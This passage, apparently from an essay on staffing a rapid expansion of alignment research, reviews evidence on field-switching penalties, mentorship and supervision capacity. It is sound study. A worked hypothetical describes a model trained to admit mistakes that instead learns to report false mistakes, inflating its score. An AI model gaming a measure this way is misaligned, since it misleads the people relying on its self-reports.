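| Preprints that became published papers within five years | Nearly all | About two-thirds |

Hill and colleagues mainly measure whether a paper is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. For papers from 2010, a straight line fitted to the share of such papers falls from about 9% at a pivot size of 0 to about 2% at 1. They estimate that moving to a new broad field, such as from physics to biology, lowers the chance of such a paper by about 40%.

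Part of the gap exists because the people who make large pivots differ from those who make small ones. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the slope of the line fell by a little under half. Something other than the pivot could still explain the rest, such as people changing direction when they run out of good ideas. So the team studied researchers with an outside reason to move, some 18,500 people who had cited a paper at least twice before it was retracted but had not helped write it. Compared with similar researchers, they made slightly larger pivots after the retraction (by 0.037), and their chance of a highly cited paper fell by 0.7 percentage points.

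This supports the view that moving itself does some harm, but the fall seems too large for moving alone to explain. Based on the general relationship between pivot size and success, such a small change should cause a drop of less than 0.3 points. The retraction probably hurt these researchers in other ways too, for instance by discrediting some of what they knew.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) describes American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China, another group under pressure to change topics. Those who changed topics had lower citation impact, but those who stayed closest to their old topics lost more funding. So a pivot can still be the right decision even if it lowers citation impact.

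*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, objects to measuring pivots by journals instead of fields and suggests that the timing of rewards might explain the result. Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they used fields, and when they counted citations over two, five or ten years. The measure is harder to fix for computer science, because databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so researchers can seem to pivot just by citing this year's conference. Three computing fields were among the ten in which larger pivots were associated with more success. Much alignment research appears at conferences of this kind, so the size of the penalty in alignment research is uncertain.

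The three-year window also limits what the penalty can show about how quickly people mature. After three years in a new field, researchers no longer count as pivoting because their recent work is in that field, so the penalty applies mainly to their first papers there. Alnor reviews several studies in which people who changed direction did well later. In one, physicists whose topics changed most between the early and late parts of their careers gained the most in citations. In another, biomedical researchers did best when they focused on a topic for three years at a time and then changed topics.

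### Scientists who turned to COVID-19

In 2020, many scientists took up an urgent problem at short notice, as surge staff in alignment would. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from that year. Some of the scientists had moved much further from their earlier work than others, which gave them a higher pivot score. One had studied bat viruses and the related MERS virus before working on how to isolate the new coronavirus, a pivot of 0.18. Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine (0.51). A third moved from the mathematics of urban crime to forecasting the epidemic (0.95).

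The COVID-19 papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each by the share of its journal's earlier papers that had become highly cited. Papers with larger pivots generally appeared in less influential journals. This held for large and small teams, for teams with and without new collaborators, and for work with and without a grant. It also held after Hill and colleagues adjusted for all these factors at once, along with the authors' age and earlier impact.

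In more than 80% of fields, scientists who published on COVID-19 had stronger records than colleagues who stayed out. They also seem to have looked for help, since they worked with new co-authors unusually often and their teams were 28% larger than normal for their field. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with better results, but didn't remove the penalty.

Larger pivots were associated with less influential journals in 89.5% of fields among 2020 papers on other subjects, but in only 59.5% of fields among COVID-19 papers. Chance alone would give about 50%. Some fields had as few as 20 papers, so many of the exceptions may be noise, but the penalty may also have been smaller where the work was urgently needed.

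Journal placement is a questionable measure of the quality of pandemic research, because journals were keen to publish on the pandemic. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2021) found that topics related to COVID-19 became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals once the pandemic had begun. The journal a paper appeared in also reveals little about whether the work helped anyone treat patients or slow the virus. A public health agency might reasonably have wanted the crime mathematician's forecasts even if they were only average.

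If alignment research had to expand quickly, it would make sense to start by recruiting people whose past work is closest to it. These might be machine-learning researchers who have studied how models fail, followed by those who have trained models for other purposes, and then physicists and statisticians. Long experience in another field probably doesn't make up for being far from the subject. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the penalty for changing fields was somewhat smaller for researchers at least ten years into their careers than for those in their first three years, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

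### Judgment, execution or standing

A scientist who moves to a new field might choose worse problems, run worse experiments or be unknown there. A laboratory planning a surge could direct people who choose badly and train people who run experiments badly. It could ignore a lack of reputation, since it cares more about whether a result is right than about who cites it.

Standing in a field clearly matters in some settings. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) shows that applicants to doctoral programmes also face a penalty for changing discipline, before they have done any research in the new one. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline reduced this penalty by about three-quarters. Admissions committees seem to treat such a letter as proof of serious interest, though applicants who can get one may also know more about the subject.

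Among published papers, standing seems to explain less. Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same author had published in the same journal, where the readers and editors were presumably much the same. The penalty was 26% smaller than when they compared all of an author's papers. The 26% is not an exact measure of the effect of standing, because weaker papers tend to end up in weaker journals, and comparing papers within a journal hides that difference. An author can also be well known to some of a journal's readers and unknown to others.

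Patents provide a check that depends less on academic reputation. Hill and colleagues used estimates of patent value based on how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued, and found that patents further from their inventors' earlier work were worth substantially less. Investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is well known among specialists, so at least part of the penalty probably reflects weaker work.

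It is much harder to tell poor judgment from poor execution. Hill and colleagues average pivot size over everyone on a team, so a statistician who led a COVID-19 project and one who did the analysis for a virologist would both count as having pivoted, although only the first had to choose the problem. The patent data again offer a hint, because Hill and colleagues suggest that companies often assign inventors to new areas. If so, many of these inventors didn't choose their own direction, and their weaker results would have to come from execution, decisions made during the project, or managers' poor choices of direction.

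Large pivots also tend to produce unusual combinations of ideas. Hill and colleagues looked at which pairs of journals each paper cites together. Highly cited papers usually combine many conventional pairings with a few rare ones, but papers with large pivots had the rare pairings without the conventional base. One would expect this from people who bring a fresh idea to a field without knowing what its researchers take for granted. However, the penalty remained among papers whose combinations were similarly conventional and novel, so a lack of convention isn't the whole explanation.

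To settle whether newcomers to a field mainly lack judgment or execution skill, someone would need to compare newcomers who led their first project with newcomers who carried out a project that an established researcher had designed. If the second group did as well as people already in the field, the first group's weaker results would mostly be due to poorer judgment. A laboratory could run this comparison by randomly assigning its new staff to the two arrangements.

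### Experience in a young field

The most experienced rater in *TASTE* had worked in AI safety for only four years, barely the length of a doctorate in most sciences. If judgment in alignment takes ten years to develop, few people can have it yet, and a surge of newcomers could not rely on borrowing theirs. If it takes two or three, many of those now considered senior have had time to acquire it, and newcomers could catch up with them fairly soon.

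Long experience may also lose value as methods change, as Sourbut argues. But fast change doesn't necessarily favour newcomers. Alnor cites a study of mathematicians around the collapse of the Soviet Union, which suddenly gave the rest of the world access to a large body of Soviet work. Generalists did better before the collapse and specialists did better after it. The study's explanation is that specialists can make better use of new knowledge when it arrives quickly. In alignment, someone who has worked on probes for four years may therefore be the first to see what a new kind of model means for probing, even if half of what they know is out of date.

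There is little evidence about the effect of experience within alignment itself. The people yams and colleagues interviewed tended to consider more experienced Connectors more useful, with some exceptions. One interviewee complained that there are many "idea guys" whose ideas aren't very good. These opinions show whom senior people trust, but not necessarily whose ideas work.

### Fast and slow starters

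Vivid individual cases can be found for either view of how quickly taste develops. Someone who thinks it comes quickly could point to Wilczek's first paper, and someone who thinks it comes slowly could point to Kenneth Wilson, another Nobel laureate, whose most-cited paper was his seventeenth and came nine years after his first. In alignment, yams and colleagues name Ethan Perez as an Iterator who has arguably developed robust taste by running experiments and taking part in the field's debates. They list Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger among the Connectors, who usually start more slowly. But they don't say when any of these people entered the field, so their examples show two routes to seniority but not how long either takes.

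Tan's and Bailey's accounts of their difficulties with interpretability also cover too little time to show when, or whether, either of them learned to set a research direction. According to yams and colleagues, some Iterators develop quickly, others slowly, and some may never lead a team.

Even with exact dates, a list of successes couldn't show what share of newcomers mature quickly, because people who tried for two years and left seldom appear on any list. Suppose ten people are known to have set an influential direction within two years of entering alignment. They would be a fifth of newcomers if 50 people entered when they did, but only one in 200 if 2,000 entered.

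A growing field also makes success look faster than it is. Someone who joined three years ago and will take eight years to succeed doesn't yet count as a success. If most researchers joined recently, nearly all the known successes will be fast, even if most people who eventually succeed take that long. Early entrants may also have found it easier to start a new direction, because nobody had yet taken the obvious ones.

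It is also often unclear when to start counting a person's preparation. Someone may read about alignment for five years as a student, take a first job in the field and publish an influential paper a year later. The preparation took one year if counted from the job and six if counted from the reading. Surge staff would have neither the five years of reading nor the self-selection that comes with it.

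A training programme could measure how fast newcomers' judgment improves by following everyone in one year's intake, including those who leave the field. It could ask them at the start and every six months afterwards to predict the results of experiments already under way, then compare their accuracy with that of senior researchers. The spread in accuracy among newcomers would matter as much as the average. If newcomers differ from each other as much as physicists do, a laboratory with six months to spare may gain more by finding the few who already judge well than by waiting for the typical newcomer to improve.

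## How newcomers can work under a senior researcher's judgment

Few newcomers already have good research judgment, so most will have to rely on someone else's at first. A senior researcher can make the judgment calls for them, which works immediately but has to continue for as long as the project does, or teach them to judge for themselves, which takes more effort early on and less later.

Whether it is better to lend judgment or teach it depends on how long the surge will last. In an invented example, lending takes three hours of a senior researcher's time per newcomer each week. Teaching takes five hours a week for the first 20 weeks, because the senior researcher has to explain each decision as well as make it, and one hour a week after that. Over a six-month surge, lending takes 78 hours per newcomer and teaching takes 106. Teaching takes less total time only after week 40, and over a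 full year it takes 132 hours while lending takes 156. Twenty weeks may be enough to learn a good deal of tactical taste, but probably not strategic taste. A laboratory that will need its newcomers for only six months therefore has good reason to concentrate on lending.

### What a written proposal settles

Senior researchers already share their judgment with fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program by writing project proposals, which Baig and colleagues used in making *TASTE*. Each proposal describes four months of work for one or two people in about 700 words, so a page or two can guide up to eight person-months. The fellows also benefit from the judgment of whoever selects the proposals.

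Suppose a senior researcher writes a proposal of this kind to find out whether a language model that learns to admit its mistakes in one kind of task will also admit them in others. Two newcomers will train a small, openly available model on 2,000 conversations about code in which the assistant admits its errors. They will then ask the model to check its own answers to maths problems, and they will count how many of its wrong answers it admits to.

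| Decision | What the senior researcher writes | What the newcomers still face |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find out whether admitting mistakes carries over from code to maths | Nothing at this stage |
| Training data | Use 2,000 conversations about code | Where to get them, and what else they have in common |
| Comparison | Train a second model on similar conversations without admissions | Whether the two sets differ in any other way |
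| Measure | Count the share of wrong maths answers that the model admits to | Whether a higher share means more honesty |
| Stopping rule | Stop if the share has risen by less than 5 points after six weeks | What to do about a rise that looks suspicious |
| Conclusion | Nothing yet | What the result implies about more capable models |

The proposal almost completely settles which problem the newcomer will work on. Strategic taste takes the longest to learn, but it is the easiest kind for a senior researcher to supply, because she chooses the problem once, before the project starts, and can take her time. Tactical decisions come up every few days, and nobody can list them all beforehand. It therefore makes sense to give newcomers the strategic decisions in writing and teach them to make tactical ones during the project.

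People who choose among proposals tend to leave tactical details for later. Baig and colleagues told their raters not to penalise a proposal for using the wrong model or dataset, because a team can fix that during the project. They also expected to adjust each project's scope afterwards, but insisted that "the info that conveys the taste needs to already be present". This is reasonable when comparing proposals, but somebody still has to notice that the dataset is wrong, as the probe project showed. In the study by Si and colleagues, researchers carrying out assigned ideas regularly changed such details.

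Baig and colleagues don't report how the fellows' own projects turned out. Their account shows how much judgment senior researchers try to put in writing, but not how often the fellows needed guidance beyond what was written.

### When a result doesn't fit the plan

After five weeks on the honesty project, the newcomers find that the trained model admits to 60 out of 100 wrong maths answers, up from 20 before training. The comparison model's rate hasn't changed. Under the stopping rule, they should continue, and they could already write a respectable report concluding that honesty carries over from code to maths.

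But one of them has been reading the transcripts and thinks the model apologises a lot. He also asks it to check its answers to 100 problems it got right. It now reports a mistake in 45 of them, up from 5 before training. Across both sets of problems, 60 of the 105 mistakes it reports are real, compared with 20 of 25 before training. The model may simply have learned to apologise whenever someone asks it to check its work.

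The newcomers take this result to the senior researcher, who has to decide what it means based on why she wanted to know. If she hoped that users could trust a model's account of its own mistakes, the method has made things worse. If she wanted an easy way to find errors for a person to check, it may have worked. Someone who checks all 105 flagged answers will find 60 errors, whereas before training they would have checked 25 and found 20.

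The newcomers can't work this out if the proposal doesn't state its purpose. Baig and colleagues told the AI model that graded proposals to apply a useful test: a sceptic should be able to tell what they would do differently because of the result. A senior researcher can explain this in a sentence or two, and the newcomers can then handle some surprises without her.

The senior researcher must also decide whether the project continues. She might give the newcomers two more weeks to add conversations in which the assistant stands by a correct answer, and tell them to stop if fewer than 80% of the model's admissions are true after that. With this new written rule, they can work alone again until they get another unexpected result. If nobody had read the transcripts, she would have seen only the rise from 20 to 60 and might well have approved the report.

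### Redwood's programme for many newcomers

The non-profit Redwood Research has tried directing the research of a whole group of newcomers at once. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) invited people to spend part of that winter on mechanistic interpretability, working out how a model's internal components produce its behaviour. Applicants needed some programming and linear algebra, but no interpretability experience or research plans. After a week of training, participants would by default do research that Redwood's staff directed. The organisers welcomed people with experience of empirical science in any field, including economics, biology and physics.

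The programme was partly practice for Redwood Research, which thought it might one day be useful to "run a huge collaborative alignment project". Redwood's staff supplied the general method and a software library that made complicated experiments quicker to set up and less prone to error.

Redwood's senior staff also needed a way to share their judgment about which results to believe. Redwood had found it hard to have many people work on interpretability in parallel because the field lacked a clear standard of evidence for explanations of a model's behaviour. It hoped to solve this with causal scrubbing, an algorithm that derives a large set of tests from a proposed explanation. Roughly, the tests swap parts of the model's internal computation that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. Because the algorithm can reject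 an explanation but can't confirm one, senior staff could use it to dismiss bad explanations quickly but would still have to judge the ones that passed.

Even experienced staff found some results hard to interpret. Redwood's researchers had identified the components that seemed mainly responsible for a small model's ability to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When they removed the influence of these components, the model did almost as well as before. The researchers found that other parts of the model had changed their behaviour to compensate, but they still didn't know how or why. A newcomer might have concluded instead that the components didn't matter.

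Buck Shlegeris, one of the organisers, thought the programme's research would probably justify the cost, but he distrusted that estimate and gave a good deal of weight to training people and gaining experience of large projects. He worried most that Redwood had selected behaviours that looked easy to interpret, which might be unlike most of what language models do. Any laboratory where senior researchers choose work for many people at once may face this problem, because the easiest work to hand over isn't necessarily the most important.

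Redwood Research wrote its page about the programme after the first run, but the page describes the research output only as a hope and lists no results. It doesn't show how much usable research the participants produced or how many surprises the staff had to sort out for them.

### Learning a mentor's reasons

Newcomers who rely on a mentor's decisions can also learn from them. Nanda advises beginners to guess both the mentor's answers and the reasons for them in advance. After a wrong guess, they should find out what the mentor knew or considered that they hadn't, then repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. Nanda says this last step is one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

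He compares learning from a mentor's answers to training a machine learning model on labelled examples, where the model is given the right answer each time. Learning only from one's own projects is more like reinforcement learning, where the model acts and is eventually given a score. Learning from labelled examples is faster, as long as the labels are right.

The honesty project shows how repeating the reasoning back can keep a newcomer from learning a much narrower lesson than the senior researcher had in mind. Suppose the newcomers hadn't yet read the transcripts, and guessed that she would tell them to write up the rise from 20 to 60. Instead, she asks how the model responds when its answer was correct. One newcomer concludes that they should always count false admissions. When he repeats this back to her, she explains that she had asked herself what the laziest habit was that could produce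 such a good score. That question would also have exposed the persona prompts in the probe project, which had nothing to do with admissions.

Repeating the mentor's reasons also partly answers the worry that newcomers only learn to agree with their mentor. A newcomer can check a stated reason much more thoroughly than a bare verdict, by looking for cases where it fails, and may find that the mentor was wrong. Still, Nanda's advice rests on his own experience as a mentor, and he doesn't compare newcomers who used these methods with those who didn't.

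### Laser builders who needed personal contact

Studies of older sciences offer some evidence about what people can learn from documents alone. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971, he interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

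The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins had spoken to had managed to build one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked there.

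In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. People who had seen another laboratory's laser would build a metal frame to hold a large capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be so long that its inductance would be too high for the laser to work.

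Collins found that the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them. Their instructions could omit a detail that anyone could have written down, because nobody knew it mattered. Visitors could copy some of these details, but they missed others, and many needed further visits and calls after their first attempt failed.

Visitors could also pick up false beliefs. One source laboratory gave the impression that builders had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratory that found precise machining impossible could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to others.

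Part of the problem was that authors didn't want to tell their readers everything. Collins thinks the early articles did little more than claim priority, and some physicists admitted that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. A laboratory's own senior researchers would have no such reason to hold back. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers, but the American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors, and changed the electrode material as a result.

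The laboratories also chose whether to seek contact, so the more determined or better-connected ones may have made more visits. Collins accepts that someone could in principle build the laser from published sources. There were only seven laboratories, but determination alone can't easily explain why those that relied on documents repeatedly failed.

Scientists still disagree about how much personal contact matters. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) calls the significance of expertise passed on this way "moot", meaning open to debate. It discusses a dispute that began when physicists in Moscow reported measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories couldn't reproduce them for about twenty years. Collins, who also studied this case, blamed at least part of the delay on knowledge that hadn't been passed on, but suggested that small additions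 to written reports would help.

Alignment researchers can copy code exactly, so a newcomer can rerun a senior researcher's experiment without guessing at the setup, as laser builders had to when placing a capacitor. But the code doesn't show why the senior researcher threw out one set of results, or which transcripts they read before trusting another.

In a weekly summary to a senior researcher, newcomers will leave out whatever they consider insignificant, as the laser builders did with inductance. In the honesty project, they might not mention that the model apologises a lot, because nobody asked them to measure that. The senior researcher should therefore look at some raw transcripts with them, especially when a result is surprising or suspiciously good.

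### Whether supervisors or postdocs teach research skills

Daily contact may matter more than the seniority of the person giving it. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*, recruited 336 biology students who had just started doctorates at 53 American universities, and analysed four years of data from 297 of them. Each year, the students submitted a piece of research writing they had written alone. Two raters who didn't know the authors scored it for twelve skills. These included forming testable hypotheses, choosing controls and spotting alternative explanations, so the scores partly measure tactical taste.

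About a third of the students improved steadily over the four years. Just over half stayed level or got slightly worse, which suggests that time in a laboratory may not be enough to improve judgment. But the yearly submissions ranged from draft papers to examination answers and dissertation proposals, so some progress may not have shown.

In laboratories where postdocs (researchers who have recently finished their doctorates) took an active part in discussions, students' odds of improving steadily were 4.2 times as high as other students' (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). If 25% of the other students improved steadily, for example, that odds ratio would put the share in these laboratories at 58%, a little more than twice as high. The confidence interval would put it anywhere between 35% and 79%.

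Senior doctoral students who joined discussions also seemed to help in some years. By contrast, Feldon and colleagues found no significant link between supervisors' activities and students' progress. Their estimates were imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from good supervision. They also tested many combinations of people and activities, so some of the positive results may be due to chance.

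These students weren't randomly assigned to laboratories, so good laboratories may have attracted both able students and postdocs who like to talk. Supervisors also deserve some of the credit if they hired those postdocs and set up the discussions. Having postdocs in the laboratory made no significant difference by itself, which is evidence that students didn't progress just because their groups were larger or richer. But the students reported who took part in discussions, and the more engaged ones may have noticed more. All of them had volunteered for the study.

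Postdocs might matter because they teach students experimental techniques. In interviews for *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities*, 26 of 32 students said they had learned these techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students. These colleagues still work at the bench every day, so they see mistakes as they happen. In an alignment laboratory, someone who had finished one or two projects could teach newcomers in the same way and pass harder questions to a senior researcher.

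### Mentors who later won prizes

A senior mentor's influence may take much longer to appear. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to study whether mentors who were good at producing celebrated research passed on that ability. This is hard to establish because the best mentors attract the best students, who might have succeeded anyway.

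To reduce this problem, Ma and colleagues compared mentors who would later win a scientific prize with similar mentors who wouldn't. They matched the two groups on eleven characteristics from before the prize, including field, publications, citations and university rank. They then looked at students who had graduated before the prize, and so couldn't have chosen their mentor because of it.

| Outcome for students of future prizewinners | Compared directly | After adjustment |
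|---|---|---|
| Winning a scientific prize | 5.2 times as likely | 2.1 times |
| Election to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Both of these, with citations in the top quarter of their field | 5.4 times | 1.5 times |

The adjusted figures, which account for differences such as the student's own citations and co-authors, are much smaller, but they may still include some selection effects. Students who meet a mentor can recognise talent that doesn't show in citation counts, and the students best at recognising it may also be the best at choosing problems. The two groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests they were comparable, but a first job is weak evidence of strategic taste. Ma and colleagues note that they couldn't assign students to mentors at random because this might harm the students' careers.

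The mentor's reputation is another possible explanation, since a mentor who has won a prize may know the people who award other prizes and can recommend former students. Ma and colleagues found much the same pattern among students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize and so had time to build their own reputations. But a famous mentor could still help these students later, so reputation is hard to rule out.

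For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records than the others, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37, and overtook them only afterwards. If they had learned better judgment, it took a decade to show, or at least for other scientists to recognise it, which is far longer than a six-month surge would last.

The most successful students had also moved to different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. In the statistical model, writing all of one's papers with the mentor, rather than none, was associated with nearly 80% lower odds of a prize. Able people may become independent sooner, so independence may not have caused their success. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who works well under a senior researcher's judgment is learning to work without it.

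According to Kellogg Insight, Uzzi believes mentors pass on their tacit knowledge best face to face. This is his interpretation, as the study has no data on how often mentors and students met. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) compared how different mentors influenced 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine. Postdoctoral mentors mattered more to the researchers' success than doctoral supervisors did. But researchers already have a record to show when they choose a postdoctoral mentor, so this comparison also mixes the effects of teaching and selection.

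Feldon and colleagues and Ma and colleagues measured different things, which may be why the first study seems to show that supervisors don't matter and the second that they do. Feldon and colleagues looked at what supervisors did and how well their students wrote about research within four years, while Ma and colleagues looked at who the mentor was and what the students achieved over a career. Both results could be right if newcomers learn to design experiments mainly from the people who work beside them and to choose problems mainly from someone more senior. Neither study tested that directly.

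### What to write down and what to discuss

A senior researcher can put much of her judgment in writing, including the problem and its purpose, the comparisons to run, the mistakes people in the area commonly make, and the results that would justify stopping. Like Collins's laser builders, she is likely to leave out things she doesn't know are important. As an easy precaution, she can have the newcomers reproduce one of her finished experiments before they start their own, and sit with them while they compare the results. Anything they do differently from her probably belongs in the instructions.

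Newcomers need regular contact with the senior researcher for decisions that depend on what they have found, such as how to interpret an odd result or whether to change the question. Someone with a year or two of experience could make many of these decisions alone, but should involve the senior researcher when the answer depends on the project's purpose. The senior researcher should also make the final judgment about what the work implies for more capable systems, although she may be wrong.

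Even with a good mentor, newcomers have to notice for themselves when a result should be questioned. The REMIX organisers called the core skill they wanted "rigorous curiosity", meaning a drive to explore every way a model might be producing a behaviour and narrow the possibilities by experiment. A laboratory can support this with routines, such as requiring everyone to read 50 raw outputs before reporting a score. But people who miss something odd in those outputs won't ask for help, and the senior researcher won't know they need it.

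A laboratory can also reduce this risk by having newcomers work in pairs, as many of Anthropic's fellows do. Suppose a project produces four results that should raise a question, and a newcomer has a 50% chance of noticing each one. The chance that all four reach the senior researcher is about 6%. If two newcomers read everything separately and tend to miss different things, they have a 75% chance of noticing each result, and the chance that all four reach the senior researcher rises to 32%. If each newcomer notices 80% of such results, that chance is 41% for one person and 85% for a pair. Choosing observant people therefore helps more than pairing them, and a laboratory that does both can safely leave much more of the work to newcomers.

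## How many newcomers one senior researcher can direct

A senior researcher has to answer newcomers' questions, so her time limits how many she can direct, however carefully they are chosen. AI safety organisations already seem to be running into this limit. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that even organisations with money to hire often lack senior people who can supervise. These organisations can't spare the time to train junior staff, so they hire only people who need very little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust.

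Interviewees also complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who execute well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials used purely for hiring, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates. These shorter trials might show who fits in, but they would presumably reveal even less about who can work independently.

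MATS describes these findings as "interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Nobody counted how many newcomers each senior researcher directed or measured how the work suffered as the number rose. Some larger organisations clearly had room for more people, but internal rules on headcount, rather than a shortage of supervision, stopped them from hiring.

Individual mentors give a rough idea of current practice. In the round he advertised in 2025, Nanda planned to supervise about eight people in pairs for 12 weeks and to meet each pair for 90 minutes a week. That is 45 minutes per person, and Alex Turner, another MATS mentor, spends about as long in his weekly meetings. But Nanda selects people very carefully. Applicants spend at least 12 hours on a research problem of their own, about 32 of them enter a five-week trial, and only the best eight or so continue. Most surge staff would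 probably need more of his time.

### A model of one senior researcher's week

Nanda argues that research taste takes very little time to use once acquired. If so, a senior researcher could contribute a little judgment to many projects. Whether she should depends on what else she would have to do for each one.

Suppose a project involves five key decisions and succeeds only if all five are right. A newcomer gets each one right 60% of the time and a senior researcher 80% of the time. She has 20 hours a week for directing projects, and each decision she takes over costs her 0.4 hours a week per project. If she takes over *k* decisions on every project and spends *r* hours a week reading each project's results, then

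expected successes = [20 / (0.4*k* + *r*)] × 0.8^*k* × 0.6^(5 − *k*)

The part in square brackets is the number of projects she can direct, and the rest is the chance that each succeeds.

If she reads no results, *r* is 0. She then needs 0.4 hours to take over one decision per project, so she can cover 50 projects. Each has a 10.4% chance of success (0.8 × 0.6⁴), which gives about 5.2 successes. Taking over all five decisions requires two hours per project, so she can cover only ten. Each has a 32.8% chance of success (0.8⁵), which gives about 3.3 successes.

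In practice, the senior researcher can't decide much without knowing what the newcomers have found. If she spends an hour a week reading each project's results, a project takes 1.4 hours of her week when she makes one decision for it and 3 hours when she makes five. She can now direct about 14 projects with one decision each or fewer than seven with five each, and making five decisions each is better.

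| Decisions taken over | Chance of success per project | Projects, no reading | Successes | Projects, one hour of reading | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 50 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 13.8% | 25 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 18.4% | 16.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 24.6% | 12.5 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2.2 |

Reading takes the same time however many decisions she makes, so once she has read the results she may as well use what she knows. The order reverses at about 20 minutes of reading per project per week. Reading raw transcripts, as the honesty project required, will easily take longer than that.

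The model also assumes that newcomers do nothing unless she directs them. Suppose instead that the laboratory already has 50 teams that could work without her. Left alone, each would succeed 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵), for 3.9 successes in all. Making one decision for every team would add only 1.3, for a total of 5.2. If she made all five decisions for ten teams and left the other 40 alone, the total would be 6.4. She should therefore concentrate her effort even if she has no reading to do, because a right decision is worth more in a project where the other decisions are also right. However, about three of the 40 unsupervised projects would succeed, and somebody would have to work out which ones.

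The assumption that all five decisions must be right matters just as much. If a project can survive one mistake, its chance of success is about 41% when she makes one decision and 74% when she makes all five. With an hour of reading, light direction then yields 5.8 successes and full direction 4.9, so it is better to spread her time across more projects. This version probably fits projects whose mistakes show up quickly in a reliable score, while the original model is closer for projects that one unnoticed confounder can ruin.

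Her advantage over the newcomers matters most. If she, like the newcomers, is right only 60% of the time, every project has a 7.8% chance of success whoever decides. With an hour of reading, she would get 1.1 successes by making one decision per project and 0.5 by making all five. If she read the results but left every decision to the newcomers, she would have time for 20 projects and get 1.6 successes. She would have to be right about 75% of the time for making all five decisions to produce more successes than leaving them all to the newcomers. The studies of untested research ideas don't establish that senior researchers have so large an advantage, although they may well have one in designing experiments and interpreting results.

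The 160 decisions in twenty probe projects would take 64 hours a week at 0.4 hours a week each, not counting time spent reading results. Three senior researchers could not provide that much time.

### Projects that wait for a decision

The model fills every one of her 20 hours, as if each question arrived just when she was free. Real questions arrive irregularly and some take much longer to answer than others, so newcomers will sometimes have to wait. A standard formula from queueing theory, for questions that arrive at random and vary a lot in length, is

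average wait = average time per question × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of her directing time that is already taken. Suppose a question takes an hour on average and she spends four hours a day on directing.

| Share of her time taken | Average wait in her directing hours | In working days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | A quarter of a day |
| 80% | 4 hours | One day |
| 90% | 9 hours | Just over two days |
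| 95% | 19 hours | Nearly a week |

As her schedule gets closer to full, the average wait grows without limit. Keeping a fifth of her time free would reduce the waits to about a day, but she could fully direct only 5.3 projects instead of 6.7, and would expect about 1.7 successes instead of 2.2.

Newcomers can often do something useful while they wait for the senior researcher's answer, such as rerunning an experiment on another model. But they may also guess her answer and spend a week on work that depends on it. A 2025 editorial in Nature recommends that supervisors hold short, regular check-ins to catch small problems before they grow. In a surge, she could also agree with each team in advance on what it should do if it hasn't heard from her within a day.

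### When one person's mistake affects every project

A senior researcher who directs ten projects can make the same mistake in all of them. In the model, suppose she makes every decision and all ten projects share one of the five, such as whether probes are a sensible way to study deception. She still has an 80% chance of getting that decision right, and the average number of successes is still 3.3. But the chance that no project succeeds rises from about 2% to about 20%. Adding senior researchers who all hold the same view won't help. If a hundred projects depend on one belief that has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is still a 20% chance that they all fail.

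A few people already strongly influence which alignment research newcomers do. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that the research directions a programme emphasises early have "massive founder effects". He had picked mentors for an early round largely from people whose writing had influenced him. When the programme won funding to grow from 30 participants to 60, he began to find this method arbitrary and worried about steering the field in the wrong direction.

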